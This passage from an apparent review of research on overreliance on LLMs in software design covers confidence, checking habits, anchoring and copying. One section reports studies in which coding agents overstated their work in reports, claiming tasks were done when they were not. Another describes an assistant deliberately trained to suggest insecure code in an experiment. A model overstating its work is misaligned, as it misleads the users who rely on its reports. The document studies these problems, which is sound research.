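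O'Brien and colleagues used the same three confidence ratings. Participating researchers' confidence in evaluating AI-generated code had almost no relationship with the number of kinds of check they reported (a correlation of 0.05), and it was not reliably associated with any of the common kinds. It was more closely related to confidence in doing the task alone (0.30) and confidence in the tool (0.33). People may therefore feel able to judge an answer because they feel capable in general, or because they already expect the answer to be good. The number of kinds of check is a crude measure, since one careful test can be worth more than three quick looks. Still, a designer's confidence in spotting bad designs is poor evidence of their ability to do so.

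### Low confidence as a reason to accept

One member of pair 15, a novice pair, said that they "don't even know the gaps of what we don't know", and concluded that they needed the human expertise senior developers usually provide, because an LLM alone wouldn't be enough. The pair used the LLM only for information and wrote the design themselves, rather than accepting whatever it suggested. Someone with so little knowledge can't easily tell whether a suggested architecture leaves out something important, so other novices might accept one because it looks more expert than anything they could produce.

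Students learning formal verification, in which programmers prove that code meets a precise specification, may have had little alternative to accepting an LLM's suggestions. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 14 master's students in Porto who were learning Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each student had 30 minutes for each of two problems and could use GPT-4.1 on only one of them. They averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with the LLM and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with the LLM, but only five passed without it.

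The students split seven to seven when the researchers asked whether they trusted the LLM's answers. Three of those who trusted it said its code was accurate, and two said they could check its suggestions with Dafny. But one student, P12, said they weren't comfortable in Dafny and so "I have to trust". The researchers counted P12 among the seven who trusted the LLM, though P12's explanation describes dependence more than belief.

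P12 also stepped in when the LLM got stuck on a problem with one variable, asking which other variable it could use instead. The LLM named the right one but couldn't make the fix, so P12 made it by hand.

Another student, P5, also lacked confidence but distrusted the LLM. P5 wrote no code for the first problem, which had to be done without help, and scored zero. With the LLM, P5 scored 19 on the second problem but still had little confidence in the solution, understandably, since it had not passed Dafny's check. P5 and P12 both failed without the LLM and did well with it, yet they described opposite attitudes to it. Low self-confidence may therefore predict reliance better than trust, though two students are too few to establish this.

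These students could at least run a program to check whether a proof held, but a novice designer who feels forced to trust a data model has no equivalent test.

People with low confidence in their own skill can also blame themselves for the LLM's mistakes. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 developers, most of them recruited from university courses, a 25-minute programming task. The 62 who regularly used AI could use any assistant, and the other 14 worked without one. The developers then watched their screen recordings and labelled their activities and feelings, and 14 of them gave interviews. Some developers blamed themselves when the AI was wrong. One said that ChatGPT was always right, so a bad answer meant they must have "messed up the prompt". Another spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken.

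People who react this way learn very little from the AI's errors. They lower their opinion of themselves, so their confidence in the AI relative to themselves rises when it should fall. Lee and See report a related result from a study of car navigation, in which the system's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where their self-confidence was high, than in an unfamiliar one.

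### Knowing enough to doubt

Wu and colleagues found that developers were more likely to accept AI suggestions when a task was very familiar or very unfamiliar. They were more sceptical of suggestions for tasks they knew but weren't fluent in, such as connecting a program to a MySQL database, even when the suggestions were correct. One developer searched Google for a link that ChatGPT had already given correctly, saying they just wanted to be sure.

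A plausible explanation is that fluent developers can quickly see that a suggestion is right, while complete beginners have nothing to compare it with. Developers with some knowledge can imagine what might go wrong but can't rule it out. Wu and colleagues base the finding largely on recordings and interviews and don't report acceptance rates by level of familiarity, so it still needs a proper test.

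Doubting a correct suggestion can also be reasonable. The developer who searched for the link couldn't know it was correct before checking, and checking took little effort. Doubt leads to under-reliance only if the developer then rejects a suggestion that would have helped.

### Why the novice designers scrutinised answers

The novices who designed the bicycle app scrutinised the LLM's answers just as the experienced participants did. Pair 6, for instance, noticed that an interface definition from the LLM had no place for a photo, and added one. If low confidence encourages acceptance, we would instead expect novices to accept suggestions most readily, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginners did accept generated code without validating it.

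Jackson and colleagues offer possible explanations but haven't tested them. The result may be due to chance, given their small sample. Novices may think high-level design matters more than "simple programming" and take more care over it. Or developers in general may be more sceptical of an LLM's answers about design than of its code.

The small sample is a serious concern, because only three of the four novice pairs, six people in all, used the LLM for their design. These novices were also working professionals, who may have known more than the beginners in the coding research. They talked through their decisions with a partner while researchers recorded them, which might have made them more careful. To test the other explanations, researchers could give the same novices a design task and a coding task with the same LLM and plant errors in its answers to both.

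The contrast between design and coding may also be weaker than it looks. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, less experienced programmers reported using about as many kinds of checks as experienced ones, and mostly the same kinds. The less experienced group might have checked less thoroughly than they said, but the survey provides no evidence that scrutiny of generated code depends on experience.

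### Confidence after using an LLM

Using an LLM can also change how confident people feel. Participants in the bicycle study said the LLM gave them more confidence in their designs. A member of pair 6 found it "good as a verification" of their design. A member of pair 17 felt less stressed because it helped them "know the unknowns", which is close to what the novice in pair 15 felt unable to do.

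Nobody measured whether the designs were better, so this extra confidence may be undeserved. An LLM's agreement is some evidence for a design, but the LLM and the designer can easily overlook the same problem. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites findings that merely using a technology such as online search can inflate people's confidence in their own knowledge. It also warns that higher confidence can lead people to put less effort into evaluating an AI's output. A designer who feels reassured by one good answer might therefore check the next one less carefully.

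In Wu and colleagues' programming study, developers who used AI were more confident that they could solve similar problems than those who worked without it, with average ratings of 3.34 and 2.07. They also performed better, with 10 of the 62 AI users getting every part of their task right, compared with none of the 14 others, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified. But the researchers grouped people by their previous use of AI, not at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or confidence from the start.

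## How designers check suggestions and what they then do with them

The harm from a careless check depends on what a careful one would have caught. Designers check an LLM's suggestion by comparing it with something else, such as the requirements document or a second answer, so they can find only the faults that make the two differ. The professional pairs and the student teams used several such checks.

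### Comparing a suggestion with the requirements or the design

Pairs 13 and 16 compared the LLM's answers with the requirements document. This is the most direct way to see whether a suggestion omits something the app must do or adds something nobody asked for. For instance, a designer can look for the part of the data model that supports each of the app's six key features.

But checking a suggestion against the requirements can't settle the many questions the requirements leave open. The single stored count of free spaces would pass this check, because it lets students see which racks have space. A designer would have to imagine the app in use to realise that the count would drift from the actual number of free spaces. The check also fails if the designer and the LLM misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

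Jackson and colleagues saw pairs 1 and 8 compare the LLM's answers with their existing design. This can reveal mismatches between two artifacts, for example when an interface definition offers the phone app a list of past parking sessions but the data model doesn't store any.

Pair 2 made its own data model before asking the LLM for one, and a member said afterwards that the LLM "caught some stuff I missed". Making a version first is useful because designers and an LLM are less likely to make the same mistake when they work separately, as long as the designers don't paste their version into the prompt. A mismatch between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong.

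Comparing a suggestion with the existing design is a weaker check when the LLM also produced that design, as it did with pair 1's data model. If that data model had stored only the single count, interface operations that matched it would have had the same flaw. Other mismatches arise because the LLM lacks information about constraints or decisions from outside the chat. Only four pairs gave it any.

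### Drawing the diagram

An LLM that answers in text can produce a diagram by writing code in a diagram language, which an online editor turns into a picture. Pair 2 did this with PlantUML, a language for UML diagrams, and pair 18 did it with Structurizr, a language for architecture diagrams.

Drawing the diagram catches syntax errors, which several student teams had to fix, because the editor can't draw invalid code. The picture also makes some other faults easier to see, such as a class with no line connecting it to anything. But the editor will draw a bad design if the syntax is valid, and a syntax error can keep a good design from being drawn. Pair 18 never got its diagram into valid Structurizr, though the architecture behind the faulty code might have been fine.

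Pair 16 went further and used a drawing program to redraw the LLM's sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system send each other messages. Redrawing might expose more faults than looking over a finished diagram, which is easy to skim, because the designer has to decide where each arrow starts and ends.

The evidence that redrawing a diagram helps designers find its mistakes is weak. Jackson and colleagues write in one place that the pair redrew the diagram to correct mistakes it had observed, and in another that the pair found the mistakes when reviewing the redrawn version. Redrawing could have helped reveal the mistakes only if the pair found them afterwards. Also, someone who copies a diagram without thinking will copy its mistakes.

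### Asking again

LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt. Pair 6 took advantage of this by entering similar prompts into separate chats and comparing the results. Pair 7 re-entered a prompt, and pair 18 cleared its conversation and started again. No other pair looked for alternatives in this way, and Jackson and colleagues found little sign of it in the student teams' logs.

If one answer stores a count and another stores parking sessions, the designers learn that they have a choice to make. Agreement is much less informative. Suppose a model proposes a count in 90% of its answers because it is a common solution in its training data. Two separate answers will then both propose a count 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), whether or not it suits the app.

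People seldom seem to compare a model's suggestion with one from a different model, which might have different tendencies. Of the 506 accounts of AI-assisted programming that O'Brien and colleagues could categorize, only two mentioned comparing the answer with another AI tool's.

### Asking the LLM to criticise its own work

Several student teams asked ChatGPT to review a design. Team 176 had it compare the class diagram and pseudocode with the assignment and with each other. Another team asked it to act out a run of the traffic simulator using their class diagram. ChatGPT identified missing methods (operations that a class can carry out), and the team told it to add them. Team 183 asked ChatGPT for the weaknesses of its own pseudocode, then for the good points, and then for an improved version.

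An LLM can be a useful reviewer of a design that people made, because it may not share their mistakes, but it is weaker at reviewing its own. A model that misread a requirement while designing will probably misread it the same way while reviewing. If its training led it to prefer the single count, the same training will favor the count during the review. Within one conversation, the model also works from text that includes its earlier answer, which may make it more likely to build on that answer than to question it.

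The wording of the request can also produce false alarms, because an LLM asked for weaknesses will usually list some even when nothing serious is wrong. ChatGPT suggested adding nine classes to team 112's list. These may have filled real gaps, but other teams complained that it added classes they didn't need.

In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested a form of self-review. They gave three models 13 written descriptions of systems, each with an expert's class diagram as the reference solution. The models wrote out their reasoning, then the diagram code. One condition used a minimal prompt, another used a prompt with detailed modelling rules, and in a third the model also reviewed its finished code for departures from the reasoning.

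| Model | Minimal prompt | Modelling rules | Rules and self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

(The scores run from 0 to 100. They combine how much of the reference solution a diagram includes with how much of the diagram is correct.)

The self-review made two models' results slightly worse and one model's slightly better. This doesn't show that all self-criticism is useless. The review compared the diagram with the model's reasoning, so a diagram that accurately reflected a misreading of the requirements would have passed. The models are also far weaker than today's best.

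The modelling rules helped all three models. They included instructions to justify each class with a quotation from the description and to re-read the description before finishing. A designer who wants an LLM to check its own work may therefore get better results by asking for evidence from the requirements than by asking for a general opinion, although Rahmanian and colleagues didn't compare these two requests directly.

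### Faults in generated designs

The student teams reported that ChatGPT's class diagrams left out important relationships between classes. ChatGPT also confused dependency, where one class uses another, with aggregation, where one class is part of another. Even after teams pointed out such mistakes, ChatGPT couldn't put the corrections into the PlantUML code, so the teams had to fix the diagrams by hand.

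Other suggestions went beyond the assignment. Team 154 rejected sound effects, game-like features and a tutorial because they were "too far from the essence of the software". The team was applying a design practice from the course, but a tutorial might have been a good idea in a teaching tool. The list of faults records the students' judgements, and nobody checked whether they were right.

Some answers were too general to be of much use. It is hard for designers to catch this by checking an answer against the requirements, because a vague answer may not conflict with any of them.

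ChatGPT sometimes contradicted itself or dropped details from earlier in a conversation. Team 171 had to keep double-checking ChatGPT's work, including parts the team had already used. Checking one version of an artifact therefore gives designers little assurance about the next if the LLM has rewritten the whole artifact.

Rahmanian and colleagues produced a more systematic list of errors for class diagrams. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 20 modelling exercises, three times each, and compared its reasoning with both the exercise and the final diagram. They sorted the errors, which they call hallucinations, into 11 types. They then gave each exercise once to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

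| Where the error arises | Types of error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the requirements and the reasoning | Unsupported class, unsupported relationship, invented detail, missed requirement | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Between the reasoning and the diagram code | Dropped element, unplanned element, contradiction, different structure | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Within the reasoning | Unfounded speculation, attention to appearance over content, misuse of notation | 1.5 | 2.0 |

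(The last two columns give the average number of errors per attempt, calculated from the published totals and percentages.)

The newer model turned its plans into diagrams almost without error but seems to have departed from the requirements at least as often as the older one. The apparent increase in departures, from 2.2 to 3.0, may be chance, because the newer model made only 20 attempts. If the pattern holds for other models, designers gain little from checking a diagram against the LLM's explanation of it and more from checking it against the requirements.

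All six of the newer model's errors in the diagram code reversed a multiplicity, which is the number of objects on each side of a relationship. In the bicycle app, one rack has many parking sessions, and each session belongs to one rack. With the multiplicities reversed, a rack could have only one session, and a session could belong to many racks. On the diagram, the only change would be a "1" and an asterisk swapping ends of a line.

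In the self-review experiment, every model's diagrams also scored lower on relationships than on classes or attributes in every condition, with relationship scores ranging from 67.5 to 86.2. This fits the students' complaints from 2023. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that written requirements often leave the details of a relationship implicit, so the model has to infer them.

Not everything in the taxonomy is a design flaw, however. One exercise described a movie shop that orders a movie when it isn't available. DeepSeek-R1 added classes for a supplier and a restocking order, which the researchers counted as unsupported because the exercise text didn't mention them. But the shop must order movies from someone, and a human designer might well have added the same classes. An unsupported element therefore gives a designer a reason to look at it, but not necessarily to delete it.

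### From the check to the design

Designers who find a gap in a suggestion can fix it themselves, as Pair 6 did with an interface definition. The pair noticed that the LLM's version had "nothing for the photo" and added a photo by hand. They must already have known from the requirements or their own plans that the app needed a photo, because they could not have found the gap from the definition alone.

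A small addition like this can require further changes. The server has to store the photo, so the data model needs a place for it, and someone has to decide who can see it and when to delete it. If the designers edited the definition outside the chat, they also need to tell the LLM about the photo, or the next artifact it generates may leave the photo out again.

Pair 12 instead deleted parts of a generated artifact that referred to requirements the document didn't contain. The pair had given the LLM only the app's goal, so it had to guess the rest. The extra material is better evidence that the prompt lacked detail than that the model can't follow requirements.

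Pair 15 picked three of the ten non-functional requirements that the LLM suggested. Picking works well for removing unneeded items from a list, but it doesn't help designers notice missing ones. If the LLM had left out a requirement about protecting students' location data, for example, a pair could have judged all ten suggestions correctly and still missed it.

Many designers asked the LLM to make the correction. Student team 101 asked ChatGPT to add students as a class, told it that all roads start and end at the edge of the map, and then proposed separating roads from intersections. ChatGPT updated the class diagram after each message. These updates don't show that the corrections were right, because an LLM may make a bad change as readily as a good one. Pair 9 had the LLM write its whole design and also steered it by adding context, first the six key features and later the whole requirements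 document.

Some designers gave up on using the LLM for part of the work and did that part themselves. Pair 13 asked it for descriptions of how the app should behave, in a structured format that programmers can turn into tests. The pair judged the answer "not useful" and wrote its own descriptions. It had given the LLM only a paraphrase of part of the requirements, which may explain the poor answer. A student team gave up trying to explain to the LLM how the simulator should measure each step of time and designed that part by hand.

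An LLM's answer can also influence a design without becoming part of it. While reviewing the responses, pair 10 decided to make part of its design more general, and pair 17 realised that it could use Google Maps instead of "re-inventing the wheel". Counting accepted and rejected suggestions would miss both effects.

### What editing shows

Jackson and colleagues conclude that teams "rarely accepted the LLM outputs as is". They don't give a count, but they watched every session, so this is probably accurate for these 18 pairs. It is good evidence that the pairs engaged with the suggestions. However, it doesn't show how many faults the pairs missed, because nobody graded the designs.

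Suppose a generated data model has eight faults and a pair corrects three of them. The result looks heavily edited, and both partners may feel that they checked it thoroughly, but most of the faults are still there. What matters is the share of faults they found:

detection rate = faults found ÷ all faults present

Here the rate is 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%. A recording shows the numerator but not the denominator. Some edits, such as renaming a class to suit the pair's taste, also don't correct a fault, and others may introduce new faults.

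The faults that pairs are known to have corrected were probably among the easier ones to notice. A missing photo or a feature from outside the requirements is visible on the page, but a pair would notice the problem with the single count only by thinking through months of use. Early edits may also make the rest of a suggestion seem safer than it is. A pair that edits the LLM's first proposal is still starting from that proposal, and can overlook better alternatives as a result.

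Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting known faults in an LLM's answers. They could also ask both partners to inspect the same artifact separately, then estimate the total number of faults with capture-recapture, a method used to count wildlife. If one partner finds six faults and the other finds four, and three of these are the same, the estimate is 6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8 faults, of which the partners have found seven. The true number is probably higher, because both people tend to miss faults that are hard to see.

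### Checking habits in other work

Research outside software design suggests that people mostly use whichever checks are easiest for the task. O'Brien and colleagues studied researchers' accounts of checking generated code and found that 52.8% described running it, 22.5% examining its output and 19.4% reading it. About 3% mentioned a test suite and 2% a colleague's review. Almost half described only one kind of check.

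These figures are low estimates because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people explicitly described. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot, but not running the code that made it, wasn't counted as having run the code. But designers can't apply the most popular check to a data model.

A comparison across different kinds of coursework is more useful for software design. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, surveyed 211 undergraduates after each of seven assignments in autumn 2025. The assignment closest to software design was a usability report, which included descriptions of typical users, sketches of screens and prototypes. (The assignment labelled "software engineering" was practice with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code.)

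Students seem to look for outside sources when they can't easily test an LLM's answer. Of those who used an LLM for the algorithms assignment, 87.8% said they tested its output. For the usability report, only 27.5% did, but 56.0% searched the web, the highest share for any assignment. In each assignment, between 71% and 82% relied on their own reasoning.

In each assignment, at most 8% of the students who used an LLM said they didn't check its output at all. But the course taught students to assess how reliable LLMs are, which gave them a reason to say they had checked. The survey also didn't measure how thorough the checks were, so "manual reasoning" could mean an hour of careful analysis or a quick look.

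Evidence about professionals' current habits is scarce. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 163 people in Finland, run from December 2025 to February 2026. Participants reported how and when they check generated code and whether they check it differently from human-written code. Määttä and colleagues have published the questions and sample details but not yet the results, and they plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about why they check code the way they do.

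Their questionnaire defined validation as anything people do to become more confident that generated code matches what they intended. Even a quick look that reassures a designer but catches nothing counts as validation, so it will matter whether the interviews show what people's checks have caught.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, suggests that their checking habits are changing in different directions. In the second survey, one participant recalled doing "a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while another was spending more time on whether generated code was correct, maintainable and secure. On average, participants felt that AI had reduced the time they spent on every surveyed task except reviewing.

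### Checking the work or the agent's report

Designers who use an agent may read its report instead of the design itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

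The published accuracy figures for two methods of detecting unfaithful claims imply that only about a fifth of the individual claims the researchers could settle were unfaithful. Dismissing every report would therefore discard a lot of accurate information, though someone who read only the reports would often be misled about part of the work.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agents had often done real work and passed real tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfinished. Another updated one form and said all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still worked the old way.

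An agent could mislead a designer in the same way. It might accurately report that it had created a data model and that the diagram rendered without errors, but wrongly add that the model supports all six features. The designer could find the error by tracing each feature through the data model, but not by reading the report more carefully.

Another LLM can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the agents' work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. A version with guidance on common kinds of unfaithful claim caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Both versions could check each claim against a detailed record. A similar record could show whether an agent added a table for parking sessions, but not whether the app should have one.

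## When suggestions are accepted with too little scrutiny

Most of the checks designers use find faults within a suggestion, but overreliance can arise in ways these checks don't address. For example, a designer can correct every name in a generated class diagram without asking whether the app needs a different design. People may stay with the first approach they see, or let the LLM choose the approach. They may take neat presentation as a sign of quality, or copy an answer because they lack the time or knowledge to judge it.

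In the two main design studies, people stayed with a first approach and asked the LLM to choose. Almost all the evidence that the way suggestions are presented misleads people, and that pressure or missing knowledge leads them to copy suggestions, comes from research outside software design.

### Staying with the first answer

Anchoring means staying close to the first solution seen and leaving alternatives unexplored. It can happen even when people check carefully. Suppose the LLM's first data model for the bicycle app stores a single count of free spaces for each rack. A pair renames a field, adds the rack's location and makes sure the count can't fall below zero. Each change improves the data model, but the pair never considers storing parking sessions instead.

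Jackson and colleagues concluded that starting from the LLM's answers "anchored the design early" in the professional sessions. Their main evidence is that only three of the 16 pairs who used the LLM for their design sought alternatives from it. One of the three, pair 18, is a doubtful case because it may have restarted its conversation to get a diagram in a valid format rather than to find a different architecture.

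Pairs in the study rarely used the LLM to widen their search, but they might not have searched more widely without it. The study had no comparison group of pairs working without an LLM, and designers fixated on early ideas long before LLMs existed.

The course had taught the student teams to generate alternatives, an expert practice. Many asked ChatGPT for lists of ideas and praised the results, but Jackson and colleagues found that few asked for a second version of a design. Those that did either repeated most of an earlier conversation or asked for another design right after the first. The assignment may have discouraged such requests, because each of the ten required conversations had to have a different purpose.

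Jackson and colleagues suggest that some professionals anchored early because they gave the LLM too much context, such as most or all of the requirements. They didn't test this or describe a mechanism, but two seem plausible. First, an LLM given all the requirements can return a design with something for every feature. The design looks finished, so the natural next step is to correct it. If the LLM is given only one feature, the designers must work out how its output fits with the rest, which gives them more chances to notice another approach. Second, a detailed prompt rules out more answers, so repeated attempts may look alike.

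The study's details don't support the conjecture. By elimination, five pairs gave the LLM the whole requirements document at some point (pairs 1, 2, 6, 9 and 18), and two of them sought alternatives. Of the six other pairs who had the LLM generate part or all of their design, only pair 7 sought alternatives. These numbers are far too small to refute the conjecture, but they are weak evidence against it. Holding back requirements also has a drawback, as pair 12 found when it had to delete material that the requirements didn't call for.

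Anchoring leads to overreliance only if the first approach is unsuitable. If it is adequate, the pair has merely missed a better one. Comparing first drafts might not have revealed the better approach. Suppose the LLM's first design would score 60 out of 100 and refinement would raise it to 70, while a different approach would start at 55 and reach 85. A pair that compared the two drafts would pick the wrong one unless it also thought about how each could develop. Nobody graded the bicycle designs, so we don't know how much, if anything, the pairs lost by anchoring.

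### Asking the LLM to choose

In Jackson and colleagues' study, three of the professional pairs asked the LLM to make a design decision. Pair 14 asked for a widely supported, easy-to-learn framework and adopted the LLM's choice, React Native. Pair 6 got only a list of trade-offs. They had been unsure which server architectures to consider, and the LLM described two options, a single program or a "serverless" system, in which a cloud company runs pieces of code on demand.

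Pair 14 handed over only the comparison of options. It set the criteria and reviewed the answer before adopting it, so in Gor and colleagues' terms it relied by adoption rather than by full delegation. This was fairly safe for a popular framework, because the amount of support and the difficulty of learning it are well documented and vary little between projects. Pair 6's question was riskier to hand over, because the better server architecture depends on things like the budget and who will maintain the system, and the LLM had only the information the pair gave it.

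Student team 177 had the same experience as pair 6. It asked ChatGPT for five ways the traffic simulator could decide which direction each car goes. When it then asked whether ChatGPT would let the user or the program choose each car's destination, it got a list of advantages and disadvantages. According to Jackson and colleagues, ChatGPT "always refused" to decide when teams asked it to. Team 183 handed over a decision less directly by asking ChatGPT to improve its own pseudocode without specifying the changes.

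These refusals confronted designers with trade-offs they had hoped to skip. Neither design study can show what happens with newer models that do choose, but research on programming shows that an assistant can end up making decisions nobody meant to give it. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 14 students in introductory programming courses to complete three tasks, the last of which was to design and build a game. The students could use any resources they liked. One asked an LLM for other game ideas, received a complete game and "used most of it because it was already done". Another asked for help getting started, received a full solution instead and spent nine minutes working with it.

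In the closest evidence from design with recent tools, students studied by Cassee and colleagues described the AI's judgment replacing their own, first on architecture and then on code. Designers who use current models probably hand over more decisions than pairs 6 and 14 did, many without noticing. Every data model contains choices, such as whether to store a count or individual parking sessions. An LLM that returns one finished data model makes these choices before the designers know they exist.

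Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so a recommendation from one might have given pair 6 a better architecture than the one they chose. But they were novices who didn't know which architectures to consider, so they would have struggled to recognise a bad recommendation.

### Trusting what looks finished

Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use two assistants to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. Both ran on GPT-4, but one, SoftAIBot, also drew on the software's documentation and suggested improvements to the user's prompts. The researchers rated SoftAIBot's instructions as about 65% accurate, compared with 38% for the plain assistant on PowerPoint and 45% on Excel. Nobody finished a task with either assistant, but 14 of the 16 participants assumed that SoftAIBot was right because its answers were well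 formatted.

The plain assistant told one participant to select a "zigzag" option from a PowerPoint menu. The option didn't exist, but the participant continued to trust the assistant. Designers rarely get a sign of error as clear as a missing menu item.

However, the researchers didn't show people the same instructions in neat and untidy versions, so the evidence for the role of formatting comes from what participants said. SoftAIBot's answers were also more accurate and more specific than the plain assistant's. On the PowerPoint tasks, 14 people trusted SoftAIBot and only four trusted the plain assistant, so their trust responded to quality. Trust in SoftAIBot was still too high, given that it was wrong about a third of the time.

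In a larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people recruited online whether they trusted each of six plans from an LLM agent to produce a correct result. The agent, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote each step-by-step plan for a different everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent as it worked, and some could do both. The other 63 could do neither, so they all judged the same plans. The table gives their results.

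| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

(He and colleagues published the share of people whose trust matched the plan's quality. For the flawed plans, the share who trusted the plan is 100% minus that figure.)

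On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because almost nine in ten people trusted a plan that failed every time. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange.

The other rows are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. The flawed credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was mostly reasonable, even though this counts as miscalibrated in the study. The sound travel plan usually failed because the agent later picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the two groups of tasks differed in perceived risk as well as plan quality.

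He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. All six had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. But the researchers didn't vary the plans' appearance, and people may have lacked the knowledge or patience to find the flaws. One participant found the planning stage hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but being able to edit evidently didn't enable them to tell which plans needed changing. On a five-point scale, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.4, while the sound plans, which had all started at 5.0, fell to between 4.3 and 4.8.

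Like these plans, a software design describes something that doesn't exist yet, and a reader can check its steps or labelled boxes against the requirements one by one. Its worst flaws may also appear only when someone puts it into practice. A data model with a single count covers the requirement to show free spaces, just as the currency plan covered both exchanges, but it fails because some students forget to tell the app when they leave. The simulation exposed the currency plan's flaw almost immediately, whereas the count might seem right for weeks.

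Professional designers should be harder to mislead than people recruited online, because judging designs is part of their job. Klatt and colleagues showed practitioners polished architecture documents, and 11 of the 13 still refused to use them without human review. But a student on team 146 in the design course admitted assuming at first that whatever ChatGPT produced would go into the final design. It is reasonable to guess that presentation misleads designers too, but no design study appears to have tested this by comparing people's reactions to the same design in polished and rough forms.

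### Copying under pressure or without enough knowledge

Nine of the 14 programming students told Hak and colleagues that they used LLMs mainly to save time. During the session, 11 copied generated code, and 11 asked for a full solution at least once. One pasted in code for a countdown timer because they "had no idea how to solve the problem", and couldn't explain the instruction that made the program pause. Another said they would put their grade ahead of their learning. A third felt at a disadvantage without an LLM because everyone else was handing in their work on time.

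Eight of the 14 students, however, described evaluating the code critically, and those who read generated code spent an average of almost four minutes on it. The countdown code was probably right, since the instruction the student couldn't explain is a standard way to make a C++ program pause. The student seems to have relied on a good answer without being able to tell that it was good, which would cause problems when an answer was wrong. The researchers recruited only students who had recently used AI on assignments, so copying may be less common among students in general.

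More knowledge may not help if nothing prompts people to use it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed 61 students in a computer security course who had used AI programming tools. Twenty-four (39.3%) trusted AI-generated code to work, another 24 distrusted it, and the rest were neutral. They were more doubtful about its security, which 31 distrusted and 11 trusted.

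The students then did two programming tasks with an assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. On the first task, it suggested an encryption method that turns identical blocks of data into identical output, which can reveal patterns. Fifty-eight of the 61 students submitted code with this weakness, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code. On the second task, 60 submitted insecure code.

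Three of the 31 students in the distrustful group avoided the weak encryption and none of the other 30 did, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Two of the three had named a secure method in their prompts, so they avoided weak encryption by knowing what to ask for rather than by catching a bad suggestion.

The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary assistants cause this problem. The tasks never mentioned security, and no group did them without the assistant. Some students might have chosen the weak encryption on their own or copied it from a website. The results do show that people can say they distrust AI-generated code and still not check it.

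Professionals can have the same problem. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and gave them a coding task to do with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just discussed the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. They also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. Developers can still catch security problems when they review the code, so leaving security out of a first prompt isn't in itself overreliance. But Bappy and colleagues argue that by then security competes with time pressure, and developers consider it less consistently.

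There is little direct evidence of either problem in design. The professional pairs were under only mild time pressure, and eight of the 18 finished before their 90 minutes ended. At least two pairs asked the LLM about security or data protection, so they did apply some of what they knew. Team 146 in the design course warned that it is easy to copy ChatGPT's response without finding out the reasons behind it, but did not say it had done so. The students Cassee and colleagues studied come closer to showing these problems, since they let AI make architectural decisions while facing deadlines and unfamiliar technology.

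Designers could easily overlook privacy, as the students overlooked security. A pair might accept a data model that tracks named students because nobody raised the question of privacy, even though they would object to the tracking if someone did.

### When a first draft is good enough

Taking the LLM's first draft is often efficient. A member of pair 1 wanted the LLM to get them "in the ballpark" so they could concentrate on refining the design, and one student team thought ChatGPT had halved the time its whole process took. Designers can't compare alternatives for every part of a system, and one who accepts a standard login screen without looking at others is usually saving time.

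Accepting a sound draft quickly is not overreliance, but designers have to decide how much to check before they know whether the draft is sound. It is worth looking further when

chance the draft is unsuitable × chance that looking reveals it × cost of fixing it later > cost of looking now

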